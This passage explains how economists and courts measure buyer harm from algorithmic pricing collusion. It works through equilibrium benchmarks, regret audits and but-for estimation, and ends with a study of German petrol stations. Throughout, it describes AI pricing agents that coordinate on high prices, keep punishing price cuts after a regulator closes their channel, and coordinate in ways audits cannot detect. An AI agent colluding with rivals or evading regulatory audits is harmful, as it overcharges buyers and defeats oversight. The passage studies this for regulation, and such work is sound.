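| Firms' profits | 1,000 | 2,025 | +1,025 |
| Total welfare | 2,800 | 3,037.5 | +237.5 |

Collusion moves 30 units to the cheaper firm, which saves 800 in production costs. It then cuts sales from 60 units to 45, which loses 562.5 of value, so total surplus is 237.5 higher. Measured from the social optimum, collusion has reduced the harm, even though buyers have lost 44% of their surplus.

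Competition experts disagree about whose gains should count (OECD, *Consumer Welfare Standards*, 2023). The case for total welfare is that profits also go to people, and that the firms in this example could repay buyers the full 787.5 and still be better off. But unless the firms do repay them, buyers have lost the money, so a measure of harm to outsiders shouldn't subtract what the colluders gained.

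### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists often express the same comparison as a ratio. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) define the price of anarchy in *Worst-case Equilibria* as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. They developed it to measure what a system loses when its users don't coordinate.

Suppose two agents each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links, and the delay on a link equals its traffic. If they coordinate, they use different links and the longest delay is 1. If each picks a link at random, neither can do better by changing its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Half the time they pick the same link and the delay is 2, so the longest delay averages 1.5, which is 3/2 of the delay when they coordinate. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that this ratio can't be higher with two identical links, however many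 agents there are.

When the price of anarchy is calculated from benefits rather than costs, it is at most 1. Trivedi and colleagues cite a general guarantee of about 63% for auctions like theirs, far below the 99.2% in their simulation. In the running example, the price of anarchy is 3,600/4,050, or 0.89. Cooperation between the sellers lowers the ratio to 0.82, whereas cooperation between the traffic agents would have improved the result. Neither ratio measures how the gains are divided.

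The basic definition of the price of anarchy assumes that agents reach an equilibrium, but learning algorithms may not reach one. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives bounds that also cover agents still adjusting their choices by trial and error.

### Comparing reality with an ideal

The economist Harold Demsetz thought that comparisons with an ideal could badly mislead policymakers. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), he criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", in which people find a gap between a real arrangement and an ideal one and conclude that the real one is inefficient. He wanted to compare arrangements that could actually exist. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticising the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) had argued that markets invest too little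 in research.

One error he warned about was the "free lunch" fallacy, which here means ignoring the cost of reaching the ideal. If the firms in the running example have equipment costs to cover, they can't stay in business at a price of 10 without a subsidy, so the loss of 722 is a poor estimate of what a regulator could recover.

However, in a passage that Conversable Economist (2021) reproduces, Demsetz accepts measuring how far each practical alternative falls short of an ideal and choosing the one that comes closest. In the made-up task, the honest team is 15 points short of the optimum and the colluding team is 20 short, so the honest team is better by 5. That difference would be the same if the best possible score were 95 or 200, so a mistake about the optimum doesn't change the ranking. But the two teams' scores give the same ranking without the optimum, which adds only an estimate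 of how much room for improvement remains.

The ranking depends on whose payoffs count. Low-cost agents charging the monopoly price produce more total welfare than the human managers (3,037.5 against 2,500) but less consumer surplus (1,012.5 against 1,250). An investigator who used total welfare would call the switch to a monopoly an improvement, even though it raised the price buyers pay from 50 to 55.

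## Deciding which equilibrium of a repeated game counts as competitive

Demsetz wanted to compare a market with alternatives that could exist. For the two sellers in the running example, the obvious alternative is what self-interested agents would do without cooperating. Most researchers take that to be the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where the price is 40. But these agents meet in every round, so 48 can also be an equilibrium price, with each agent doing the best it can given how the other would react. A firm accused of overcharging could therefore argue that its agent was competing.

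### The folk theorem in the running example

Suppose each agent sells q units in every round, and both switch to 30 units for good as soon as either of them sells any other amount. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let C be an agent's profit per round while both keep to q, D the most it could earn in one round by breaking the pattern, and N the one-shot Nash profit of 900. If the discount factor is δ, keeping to q is worth C/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking the pattern is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to q is at least as good when

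δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

For the observed outcome, this gives a threshold of 36/124, or 0.29, the same as before. At the joint-profit maximum, an agent that broke the pattern would sell 33.75 units and earn about 1,139 instead of 1,012.5, so the threshold is 9/17, or 0.53.

Even very impatient agents can raise the price a little. In this market, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain an output of q per agent is 9(30 − q)/(150 − q), which falls to zero as q approaches 30. With a discount factor of 0.1 the agents can hold a price of 42.7, and with 0.2 a price of 45.5. As the discount factor approaches 1, they can hold any price from 40 to almost 70, the price at which profits fall back to the Nash level.

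Punishment doesn't have to last forever to sustain a high price. In the delegation experiment of Normann and colleagues, the one-shot equilibrium prices are 0, 1 and 2, and a grim trigger adds 3 and 4. Their algorithm sustains a price of 4 with a single round of punishment. A firm that undercuts this price gains 60 immediately but loses 90 in the next round, so charging 4 is worthwhile if the next round counts for at least two thirds as much as the current one. The experiment met this condition, since each game had a 95% chance of continuing.

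Harsher threats make still more prices possible. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players can see past choices and are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria with any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. Payoffs are feasible if some mix of choices in the stage game produces them on average. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which players need only a limited memory of past rounds and can get as close as one likes to each of these payoffs.

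In the running example, an agent can sell 90 units and push the price down to 10 or less, so its rival cannot make a profit. Any price strictly between 10 and 100 gives both agents some profit, so patient agents can sustain any such price. They can even get stuck at 25, where each sells 37.5 units and would rather sell fewer, if each expects the other to respond to a cut by flooding the market.

"What self-interested agents would do" therefore describes a range of prices. Buyers who paid 48 lost almost 2,698 compared with an equilibrium near 10, but gained almost 1,352 compared with one near 100. This range is as wide as the gap between price-taking and having no market.

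### All 101 equilibria of a small market

Most repeated games have too many strategies to list every equilibrium. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) makes this possible by reducing the two-seller logit market of Calvano and colleagues to three prices: the one-shot Nash price, the monopoly price and the midpoint between them. Each seller remembers only the last pair of prices. There are nine possible pairs, so a strategy is a list of nine responses, and each seller has 3⁹, or 19,683, strategies.

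Across all discount factors, 101 pairs of strategies are equilibria. The table groups them by the prices that most starting points lead to.

| Outcome | Price | Equilibria | Profit index | Buyers' loss per round compared with one-shot Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly collusive | 1.70 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Fully collusive | 1.93 | 25 | 1 | 0.39 |

Almost three quarters of the equilibria leave buyers worse off than the one-shot Nash equilibrium does. This share isn't the probability of collusion, because sellers may be much more likely to reach some equilibria than others, and which equilibria exist depends on the discount factor.

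Even the 28 competitive equilibria are less competitive than they look. Only one has both sellers charge the low price whatever happened before. The other 27 contain a grim trigger. If both sellers charged a particular high price in the last round, they charge it in every later round unless one departs from it, after which both end up at the low price permanently.

The collusion index doesn't capture this because Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculate it from the outcome that most starting points lead to. On average, about seven of the nine possible starting pairs in this group lead to the low price, so the index is 0. But if the sellers started at a high price protected by such a trigger, the same strategies would keep them there. So the same pair of programs could cost buyers nothing in one market and up to 0.39 a round in another, depending only on the opening prices.

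An investigator who measures harm from the prices buyers actually paid will count that loss. An investigator could go wrong by testing two programs from a low starting price, finding that they stay there, and using them as an example of competition. But Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that Q-learning programs rarely end up with grim triggers. They usually return to high prices after a punishment, so a test from almost any starting point would reveal the collusion.

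### Counting only repeated stage-game equilibria

The simplest way to narrow the range is to accept only equilibria in which the sellers repeat an equilibrium of the stage game. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that this is what economists mean by competitive prices. Under his rule, every other equilibrium of the repeated game is non-competitive, even though no seller could gain by changing its strategy. In the running example, the benchmark is then 40 and buyers lost 448.

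This rule suits a measure of harm from cooperation because it keeps the cooperation out of the benchmark. An investigator who treated the agents' restraint at 26 units as ordinary competition would set the benchmark at 48 and find no harm.

Hartline's rule is better understood as a standard that sellers should meet than as a forecast of what they would do without their agents. People who set their own prices in the delegation experiment averaged 3.12 by the fifth game, well above the highest one-shot equilibrium of 2.

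The rule also depends on what counts as a single move. In the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants choose a complete pricing algorithm from a short menu and can't revise it during the game. The paper points out that this turns the whole repeated game into one simultaneous choice. Every price from 2 to 10 can then be a Nash equilibrium of that choice, but the experiment's competitive benchmark is still 2, the price at which each seller makes its best reply without reacting to anything.

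A seller could claim that a price of 10 is a one-shot equilibrium because the seller chose its algorithm only once. To prevent that, Hartline's rule has to define the stage game as choosing a price or quantity, not choosing a program that will set it.

### Equilibria without threats

Many economists have held that high prices can last in equilibrium only if sellers reward one another for keeping prices up and punish one another for cutting them. If they were right, any equilibrium without threats would have competitive prices, and an investigator could accept it as the benchmark.

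The proof that Quanta Magazine described shows that this doesn't work. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) models two sellers with no costs who compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller wins. If prices can move in very small steps, the one-shot Nash price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, has no regret, meaning that over time it earns almost as much as it would have with the best fixed price. The other picks its prices at random with fixed odds.

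Suppose the second seller is careless and picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A learner that charges p wins the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at 0.5. It therefore learns to charge 0.5, and the buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive level, even though only one seller prices at random.

The second seller can do better by randomizing its price so that the chance it charges at least p is 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range, so a tiny change in the odds makes it prefer a price just below 1. The learner wins 37% of the sales at that price. The second seller wins the rest at lower prices and also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays 0.74 on average.

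Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically that the average price was close to this level for price grids of up to 200 steps. They proved a more general but weaker result. If the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn some fixed share of the monopoly profit, however small the price steps are. With a somewhat stronger type of learner, the two algorithms can also form an equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching algorithms.

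An investigator who accepted every equilibrium without threats as competitive would therefore have to accept a price of 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues instead keep the stage-game equilibrium as their benchmark and suggest that the definition of collusion may need to expand to cover sellers who make no threats.

Hartline, who thinks collusion requires two parties, replies that only one of the sellers is acting non-competitively, because the learner is making its best reply to the demand it faces, as any good pricing program would. He argues that a reasonable definition must leave each seller some way to avoid colluding, and that the learner is already acting in that way. He also denies that the second seller's conduct is reasonable because it is profitable, since such conduct is the kind of planning that keeps prices from being competitive.

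The two sides agree about what the buyer loses, because both measure it from the stage game, but they disagree about who is responsible. If Hartline is right, the loss comes from one seller's conduct and not from cooperation, so ordering the sellers to stop cooperating would be the wrong remedy. He admits that a regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller that is manipulating the market from one that overcharges out of ignorance, and concludes that regulation has to cover both.

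Threat-free equilibria can also have prices below the one-shot Nash level. The proof that such an equilibrium exists applies to any repeated game, including the running example. If one agent always sells 45 units there, a learning rival will settle at 22.5. This lowers the price to 32.5 and leaves buyers 478 better off than at the one-shot Nash price. The committed agent earns 1,012.5 and the learner about 506. Committing in advance increases the committed agent's profit in both markets, but it raises the price when sellers choose prices and lowers it when they choose quantities.

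### Equilibria that depend only on the current state

Another approach is to count only Markov perfect equilibria as competitive. In these equilibria, each seller responds only to facts that still affect profits, and its response is the best available in every situation that could arise. In the running example, last round's quantities don't affect today's demand or costs, so sellers can't punish each other for them. They repeat the stage-game equilibrium, and the benchmark is again 40.

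The result is different if past choices are still in force. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) study two firms that take turns setting a price, so each price lasts two rounds. In their example, the firms have no costs, buyers purchase 1 − p units from the cheaper firm at price p, and prices are multiples of 1/6. If the firms chose at the same time, they would charge at most 1/6.

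When two firms take turns setting prices, they can stay at the monopoly price of 1/2 and earn 4.5 each per round, half the monopoly profit of 9. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 earns 8 that round, but its rival then cuts to 1/6. If the first firm then returns to 1/2, it earns nothing for two rounds before its profit recovers to 4.5. It makes 8 over the three rounds instead of 13.5, so a patient firm won't make the first cut. The rival's reaction works like a punishment, but it depends only on the current price.

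Markov strategies don't lead to a unique benchmark here, because the same market has another equilibrium in which prices move in cycles. In general, Maskin and Tirole find that the stable prices for patient firms form an interval that lies well above cost and includes the monopoly price. They argue that the monopoly price is the most plausible, because firms in any of the other symmetric equilibria would want to renegotiate.

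Committing to an algorithm can raise prices in a similar way. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) studies sellers whose algorithms react to each other almost instantly but whose owners can revise them only occasionally. Suppose two sellers each charge either a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

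If both A's and B's algorithms always charge the low price, both earn 1 indefinitely. B can do better with an algorithm that copies A's price. It still charges the low price for now, so B earns no less in the meantime. When A gets a chance to revise its algorithm, its best option is one that opens with the high price and then copies B's price, after which both earn 2. Repeating the one-shot Nash price is therefore not an equilibrium here, although it always is in an ordinary repeated game.

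Lamba and Zhuk show that with more than two prices, both sellers always earn at least the one-shot Nash profit. At least one eventually earns about as much as it would under monopoly, or more, if the price steps are small or the sellers give enough weight to later revisions. If each agent in the running example chose between selling 30 and 22.5 units in this way, both could end up at 22.5 by the same reasoning, with a price of 55. With 55 as the benchmark price, buyers who paid 48 gained 339.5.

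This Markov result relies on sellers responding only to each other's current algorithms. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, also let sellers respond to the whole history of algorithms. Patient sellers can then reach a wide range of outcomes again, including the low price. The patient case is the realistic one, since a seller that revises its algorithm about five times a year and faces 5% interest would value a dollar of profit in the next stage at about 0.99 dollars now. Lamba and Zhuk prefer the Markov result because the alternatives need long, irregular sequences of algorithms that they find unrealistic. That is a sensible reason to expect high prices, but it doesn't make those prices competitive.

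Differences in pricing speed also matter. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) document that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. In their model, simple algorithms can raise prices in a Markov perfect equilibrium that they describe as competitive.

In the two-seller logit market, both prices can exceed the one-shot Nash price of 1.47 without any agreement or threat between the sellers. Suppose one seller sets its price for a week and the other responds immediately. The slow seller knows that if it charges more, the fast one will too, so it charges 1.64, and the fast seller charges 1.54. Compared with the Nash outcome, both sellers earn more and buyers lose 0.11, which is more than a quarter of what they would lose under monopoly.

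A fast seller can also use its speed more aggressively. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyse a firm that can commit to its algorithm for several periods. The firm maximises its own profit, constrained only by its rival having to find it worthwhile to go along. They call the result a coercive equilibrium.

Whether an investigator should include such effects in the benchmark depends on where the timing comes from. If one firm can update its prices only once a week because it prints a catalogue, a market without cooperation would have the same delay, so the sequential price is the right comparison. But if a firm adopted an agent to react faster or commit for longer, the timing is part of the conduct under investigation, and including it in the benchmark would hide some of the harm.

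### What learning selects

Another way to choose an equilibrium is to run learning algorithms and see which one they reach. This would replace a debate about definitions with an experiment, but the result depends heavily on the algorithm.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that Q-learning programs can settle, with high probability, on almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, provided their initial estimates of future profits are already close to the ones that support that outcome. Learning therefore doesn't narrow the range of outcomes much unless the researcher also explains where those estimates start.

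Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study a learner that does favour particular outcomes. Each player forms a belief about how its rivals behave, responds to that belief, and tests it against what they did. It replaces beliefs that fail the test. It also occasionally replaces beliefs that pass, but less often when it is earning more.

The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to upset an equilibrium. If mistakes and random changes are very rare, the players spend almost all their time in equilibria where the worst-off player does as well as possible. (This assumes they all become less adventurous at the same rate as their payoffs rise.)

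Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose quantities, as the agents do in the running example. If the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe one another accurately, suitable learning settings ensure that even the worst-off firm earns more than the one-shot Nash profit. Firms with equal costs can end up arbitrarily close to monopoly. In the example, the two agents would then produce about 22.5 units each, and the price would be near 55. A longer memory can raise the payoff that learning selects for the worst-off player, and never lowers it.

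Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, reach the opposite result for a different class of learners. These agents almost never choose an action if some other action would have earned more in nearly every round so far. The class includes many standard algorithms, and such an agent stays in it when given a limited memory. Nisan and Zerah prove that in the two-seller logit market, these agents set prices close to the one-shot Nash price almost all the time.

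The same reasoning applies to the running example. Selling more than 45 units always earns less than selling 45, so both agents learn not to do it. Once neither sells more than 45, selling fewer than 22.5 always earns less than selling 22.5. The range keeps narrowing, in the same steps as when each agent repeatedly makes its best reply to the other, until only quantities close to 30 remain.

But with three sellers, this process stops after its first step. If the other two may each sell anything up to 45 units, an agent's best reply could be anything from 0 to 45, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the price.

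Foresight explains the difference between domination-avoiding agents and Q-learning programs. Only the Q-learning programs will accept a smaller profit now for a larger one later. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's simulations, their average collusion index rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.95.

Even foresighted programs may not collude with a rival they didn't train with. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had trained with different partners at the higher discount factor, the average index fell to 0.14. The high prices had depended on each program's experience with a particular rival. Rematching could help investigators estimate what the same programs would charge without their learned coordination, although some of the drop may come from incompatible strategies.

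But "what learning selects" is a circular benchmark if the learner is the agent under investigation. If two of Wang and Wu's learners reach a price of 55 and the investigator sets the benchmark at 55, the measured harm is zero by construction. Comparing them with different learners is more useful. Nisan and Zerah show that firms could have used well-known algorithms that reach the competitive price with two sellers, so a firm can't argue that 40 is unattainable.

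### Choosing the range to report

Since no single rule suits every market, an investigator might prefer to report the harm for several equilibria. The table applies the rules to the price of 48. The rows for algorithms and learning assume two agents that meet the conditions of the relevant model.

| What counts as competitive | Benchmark price | Buyers at 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium of the repeated game | 10 to 100 | lose up to 2,698 or gain up to 1,352 |
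| Equilibria that a return to one-shot Nash can support | 40 to 70 | lose up to 448 or gain up to 902 |
| The stage-game equilibrium, repeated | 40 | lose 448 |
| One agent commits to 45 units, the other learns | 32.5 | lose 926 |
| Each firm commits to an algorithm in turn | 55 | gain 339.5 |
| Wang and Wu's learners | about 55 | gain about 339.5 |
| Domination-avoiding learners | about 40 | lose about 448 |

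The first row is too wide to be useful. Almost any price would count as harmless under it, because a strategy with a severe enough threat could support that price. The second row has the same problem to a lesser degree.

A better range leaves out equilibria that depend on punishment and varies only the facts about the market that remain uncertain. Suppose the investigator isn't sure whether the firms choose their quantities at the same time or one has to commit first, for example by building a plant. If they choose at the same time, the benchmark is 40 and the loss to buyers is 448. If one commits first, the benchmark is 32.5 and the loss is 926. Both figures measure the harm from cooperation, and learning more about how the firms make decisions would show which is right.

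### Regret audits

Regulators may want to test a seller's conduct without choosing among these equilibria. Hartline's survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), describes an audit that calculates, for each price a seller charged, how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best alternative price in the rounds when it charged that price. This extra profit, averaged over all rounds, is the seller's swap regret. A competitive seller's swap regret should shrink towards zero as it learns.

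A seller can pass this audit whatever its rivals do, and the regulator doesn't need to see the seller's code. If every seller passes, the market ends up close to a stage-game equilibrium, or to a slightly broader kind of equilibrium that allows for sellers with private information. In the market of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a learner with this guarantee would pass, but the seller that keeps drawing high prices would fail.

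The audit needs a good estimate of costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) treats a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its regret vanishes for at least one cost the regulator considers possible. In the running example, 48 is the one-shot Nash price at a cost of 22, so the agents would pass if the regulator couldn't rule out that cost. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found in simulations that a regulator who knows very little about costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

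It can also take a lot of data. With the statistical test in Hartline's survey, halving the regret that the regulator tolerates requires about four times as many rounds. Some coordination may go undetected however much data there is. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a way for sellers to coordinate that neither regret audits nor tests of price levels can distinguish from an honest but noisy market.

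Even a perfectly accurate audit of regret doesn't measure what buyers lose, because regret is profit that the seller passed up. The table compares regret with buyers' losses when both agents in the running example sell the same quantity and the regulator knows their costs.

| Units per firm | Price | Each seller's regret per round | Buyers compared with one-shot Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 55 | 126.6 | lose 787.5 |
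| 26 | 48 | 36 | lose 448 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | – |
| 34 | 32 | 36 | gain 512 |

Two agents that each sell 34 units have the same regret as two that each sell 26, but the first pair has made buyers better off by selling too much. A regulator that fined sellers in proportion to their regret would fine both pairs the same amount.

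## Estimating what prices would have been in a real market

A court can't rerun a real market without the conduct in question, so to set compensation it has to estimate what the market would have been like without it. This is called the but-for world. The overcharge is the price buyers paid minus the price in that world.

Most of the practical experience comes from cartel cases. The European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages Based on Breaches of Article 101* (2011) is a draft guide for judges and parties in such cases. The Commission adopted the final guide in June 2013 (Mondaq, *EU Competition Newsflash*, 2013), and Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages* describes it as very much the same as the draft. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, has published a newer equivalent, the *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023), and neither guide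 binds a court.

Both treat defining the but-for world as the central problem. The European Commission doesn't expect a single true figure for the harm, "only best estimates relying on assumptions and approximations".

### Deciding what to take away

Suppose both firms in the running example got their agents from the same vendor, which pools their sales data, and both have promised to follow its recommendations. Buyers could object to the software, the promise, the pooling, or the way the agents react to each other, and each objection calls for a different but-for world. Rental-pricing software has led to similar disputes.

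| What the but-for world removes | What is left | Price | Buyers at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | Human managers with a cost of 25 | 50 | gain 102 |
| The promise to follow the advice | Agents that follow it anyway, for fear of retaliation | 48 | no change |
| The pooled data | Agents that watch each other but coordinate less well | 44 | lose 216 |
| The ability to react to each other | Agents that compete | 40 | lose 448 |

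A court would have to check the assumptions behind the two middle rows. One is that fear of retaliation would have kept both agents at 26 units without any promise. The other is that agents without pooled data would have reached a price of 44.

If the buyers' complaint is about the pooled data, the right but-for price is 44. A court that removed the software from the comparison would offset the harm from pooling with the software's cost savings and find no loss. If it instead removed both the pooling and the agents' ability to react, it would blame the pooling for coordination that would have happened anyway, and the measured loss would more than double. Removing more than the disputed conduct can therefore make the harm look too small or too large.

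Sometimes the data pooling is hard to separate from the rest of the software. The vendor may argue that it could never have built the software without pooled data. If so, the market without pooling would have the managers instead, with their cost of 25 and their price of 50. A court could test this by checking whether firms elsewhere cut their costs as much with software that used only their own data.

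An analyst can also remove too little. The European Commission points out that a cartel can change which firms survive in a market, so the but-for world may contain different sellers. The CNMC notes that firms facing little competition may also let their costs rise. If competition would have pushed the agents' cost down from 10 to 7, the but-for price would be 38 instead of 40.

For the rest of this example, the disputed conduct is the cooperation as a whole, so the correct but-for price is 40. The court has to estimate that price from data.

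### Comparing the same market before and after

The simplest method compares the price during the conduct with the price in the same market before or after. It needs data from only one market, where the product and the buyers probably stayed much the same. It assumes that nothing else affecting the price changed, or that the investigator can correct for whatever did.

Comparing the agents' price of 48 with the managers' price of 50 understates the overcharge, because costs fell from 25 to 10 and competing sellers would have passed on some of that saving. Without a correction for this, the overcharge is −2 and there appears to be no harm.

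To correct for this, the investigator needs to know how much the price changes when the cost changes. Suppose that in earlier years the managers charged 48 when their cost was 22 and 52 when it was 28. The price moved by two thirds as much as the cost, so a fall of 15 in cost should have lowered the price by 10, to 40. The CNMC calls this the predictive approach, because it uses data from the period without the conduct to predict what the price would have been later.

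The overcharge is then 8 on each of 52 units, or 416. Buyers also lose 32 from purchases they no longer make, which brings the full loss to 448, but the 32 is harder to claim because they have no receipts for it.

If the buyers are shops, they may recover some of the overcharge from their own customers. Suppose they add 5 to the price of each unit they resell. Their customers then bear 260 of the 416 and the shops bear 156, plus any profit they lose because they sell less. Under Spanish law, each can claim only the part it bore. Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission adopts Passing-on Guidelines* (2019) describes the Commission's separate guidelines on estimating these shares. Who bears the 416 doesn't matter for total harm to outsiders, provided nobody counts it twice.

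The correction for costs has a large effect on the result. The two-thirds figure comes from years when the cost was between 22 and 28, and an investigator can't be sure it still holds at a cost of 10.

| Share of the cost saving that buyers would have received | But-for price | Overcharge per unit | Overcharge on 52 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 42.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 8 | 416 |
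| All | 35 | 13 | 676 |

In this market, a monopolist would pass on half of a cost saving and price-taking sellers would pass on all of it. An investigator who assumes full pass-through because it sounds fair to buyers is partly switching to the price-taking benchmark.

Another approach is to fit one equation to the data from both periods, in which the price depends on the cost and on whether the conduct was going on. The estimated effect of the conduct is the overcharge. This uses more data, but it usually assumes that prices respond to costs the same way in both periods, and cooperation may change that response. It also fails if the cost was always 25 before the agents arrived and always 10 afterwards, because the effects of cheaper production and cooperation then can't be separated.

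If the conduct has ended, the investigator may have prices from before and after it. The European Commission describes drawing a straight line between these prices and using it to estimate the but-for price during the conduct. This works when costs and demand change gradually. In the running example, the line would fall from 50 to 40, so halfway through the period the estimated but-for price would be 45 and the estimated overcharge 3. The true overcharge was 8 throughout, because the cost fell all at once when the agents arrived.

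### Finding a clean period

A before-and-after comparison also requires dates for when the cartel began and stopped affecting prices. Competition authorities often note signs in their decisions that a cartel started before the official date, and its effects can outlast it. A German appeal court in Karlsruhe held that a cartel was still influencing prices in the five months after it ended. But firms sometimes undercut one another aggressively for a while after a cartel breaks up, which makes prices from that period too low to use as a benchmark.

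Statistical tests for a structural break can help by looking for the date when prices start to behave differently. Investigators can also leave out the months around the start and end of the conduct, but the CNMC warns that the further the remaining months are from the conduct, the more other things will have changed.

A period that the conduct may have affected can still be a useful comparison. If prices in that period were already too high, the comparison understates the overcharge, so the estimate is a minimum. The European Commission accepts such estimates but notes that a sharp fall in costs can undermine them. Suppose the agents stop cooperating just as their cost falls from 10 to 4, and competition brings the price to 36. An investigator who ignores the change in cost will find an overcharge of 12 when the true figure is 8, so the estimate is no longer a minimum.

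AI agents may make it harder to find a clean period after the conduct. A human sales manager can obey an order to stop talking to a rival and still remember what the rival charged. A program that has learned to punish price cuts will also keep punishing them after a regulator closes its private channel, unless someone retrains it.

### Comparing with another market

Instead of prices from another period, an investigator can use prices from another place or for a similar product as the benchmark. This assumes that the two markets would have had the same price without the conduct. That assumption is often too strong, so economists prefer to compare how prices changed in the two markets, a method called difference-in-differences.

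The European Commission gives the example of an imaginary flour cartel. The price of a bag of flour rises by €40 in the country with the cartel. In a country without one, it rises by €10 over the same period because grain has become more expensive. The cartel therefore accounts for €30 of the €40 increase. Comparing the two increases removes the effect of any fixed difference between the countries, such as higher wages in one of them, and of any change that affects both equally.

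This method assumes that prices in both markets would have changed by the same amount without the conduct, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe whether the assumption holds during the conduct, but it is more believable if the two prices moved together for years beforehand. It fails if something else affects the price in only one market. In the running example, if a new tax of 3 a unit applied only in the comparison market, the price there would end up at 42 instead of 40, and the estimated overcharge would be 6.

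The investigator also has to choose among comparison markets that may differ in important ways. Suppose human managers charged 50 in each of three candidate markets at the start, and the price in the agents' own market fell by 2 over the period.

| Comparison market | Later price there | Change there | Estimated overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, no cooperation | 40 | −10 | 8 |
| Same software, price pulled up by the agents' market | 44 | −6 | 4 |
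| Still run by human managers | 50 | 0 | −2 |

The choice of comparison market determines what the but-for world removes, even if the investigator never says so. Using the market still run by managers, which has had nothing to do with the agents, removes the software as well as the cooperation and gives the same answer as the uncorrected before-and-after comparison.

In the market at 44, sellers may have been able to charge more because some buyers went there to avoid the agents' high price. With 44 as the but-for price, the overcharge is 4 on each of 52 units, or 208, which is half the true figure. The estimate is still useful to buyers who only want to prove a minimum loss. It would be misleading in a study of whether such agents do much harm, because a low figure could mean either that they do little harm or that they harm buyers in both markets.

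A neighbouring market is more likely than a distant one to have similar costs and customers, but the conduct is also more likely to have affected it. Choosing a distant market doesn't help much if the same vendor sells its software there too.

The European Commission notes that the comparison market only has to resemble the affected market in everything except the infringement, so it need not be perfectly competitive. For the two sellers in the running example, that means another market with two sellers that don't cooperate, where the price is 40. This method therefore usually comes closer to the one-shot Nash benchmark than to the price-taking one.

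### German petrol stations

The best-known study of pricing software in a real market, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), compares petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations used the software or when those stations had adopted it, so they tested each station for structural breaks in several measures of pricing behaviour that they expected the software to change. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method detected real adoption.

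Stations may have been more likely to buy the software where local conditions led them to expect higher profits, in which case their margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station adopted. This works if the headquarters' decision affects local margins only by getting the station to use the software.

The comparison is between stations that adopted and stations that did not, and the result depended on how many competitors a station had.

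| Local market | Who adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No increase |
| Two stations | One of them | No change |
| Two stations | Both | Up 28% |

The 28% figure comes from a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. It refers to an increase in the margin, the part of the price left after the station has paid for the fuel. If a station kept 10 cents of a €1.40 price, a 28% increase in its margin would add 2.8 cents, or 2%, to what drivers pay.

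The pattern across markets is stronger evidence than the size of the increase. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should have gained as well. In Brown and MacKay's model, a single fast seller is enough to raise both sellers' prices, but in markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition".

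The study can't show how this happened. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have stopped experimenting too soon, like Colliard and colleagues' market makers. Stations that bought their programs from the same supplier may also have received similar advice. A regulator would need a different remedy in each case.

The study's but-for world is one without the software, so it uses the comparison with human managers. That could be seriously misleading in the running example, where the margin rose from 25 under the managers to 38 under the agents while the price fell. Even competing agents would have had a margin of 30. The problem is smaller for petrol, because pricing software doesn't make fuel cheaper for stations to buy, so a higher margin usually means a higher price. But if the software saved stations money in other ways, competing stations might have passed some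 of the savings on to customers, and the study would leave out that part of the loss.

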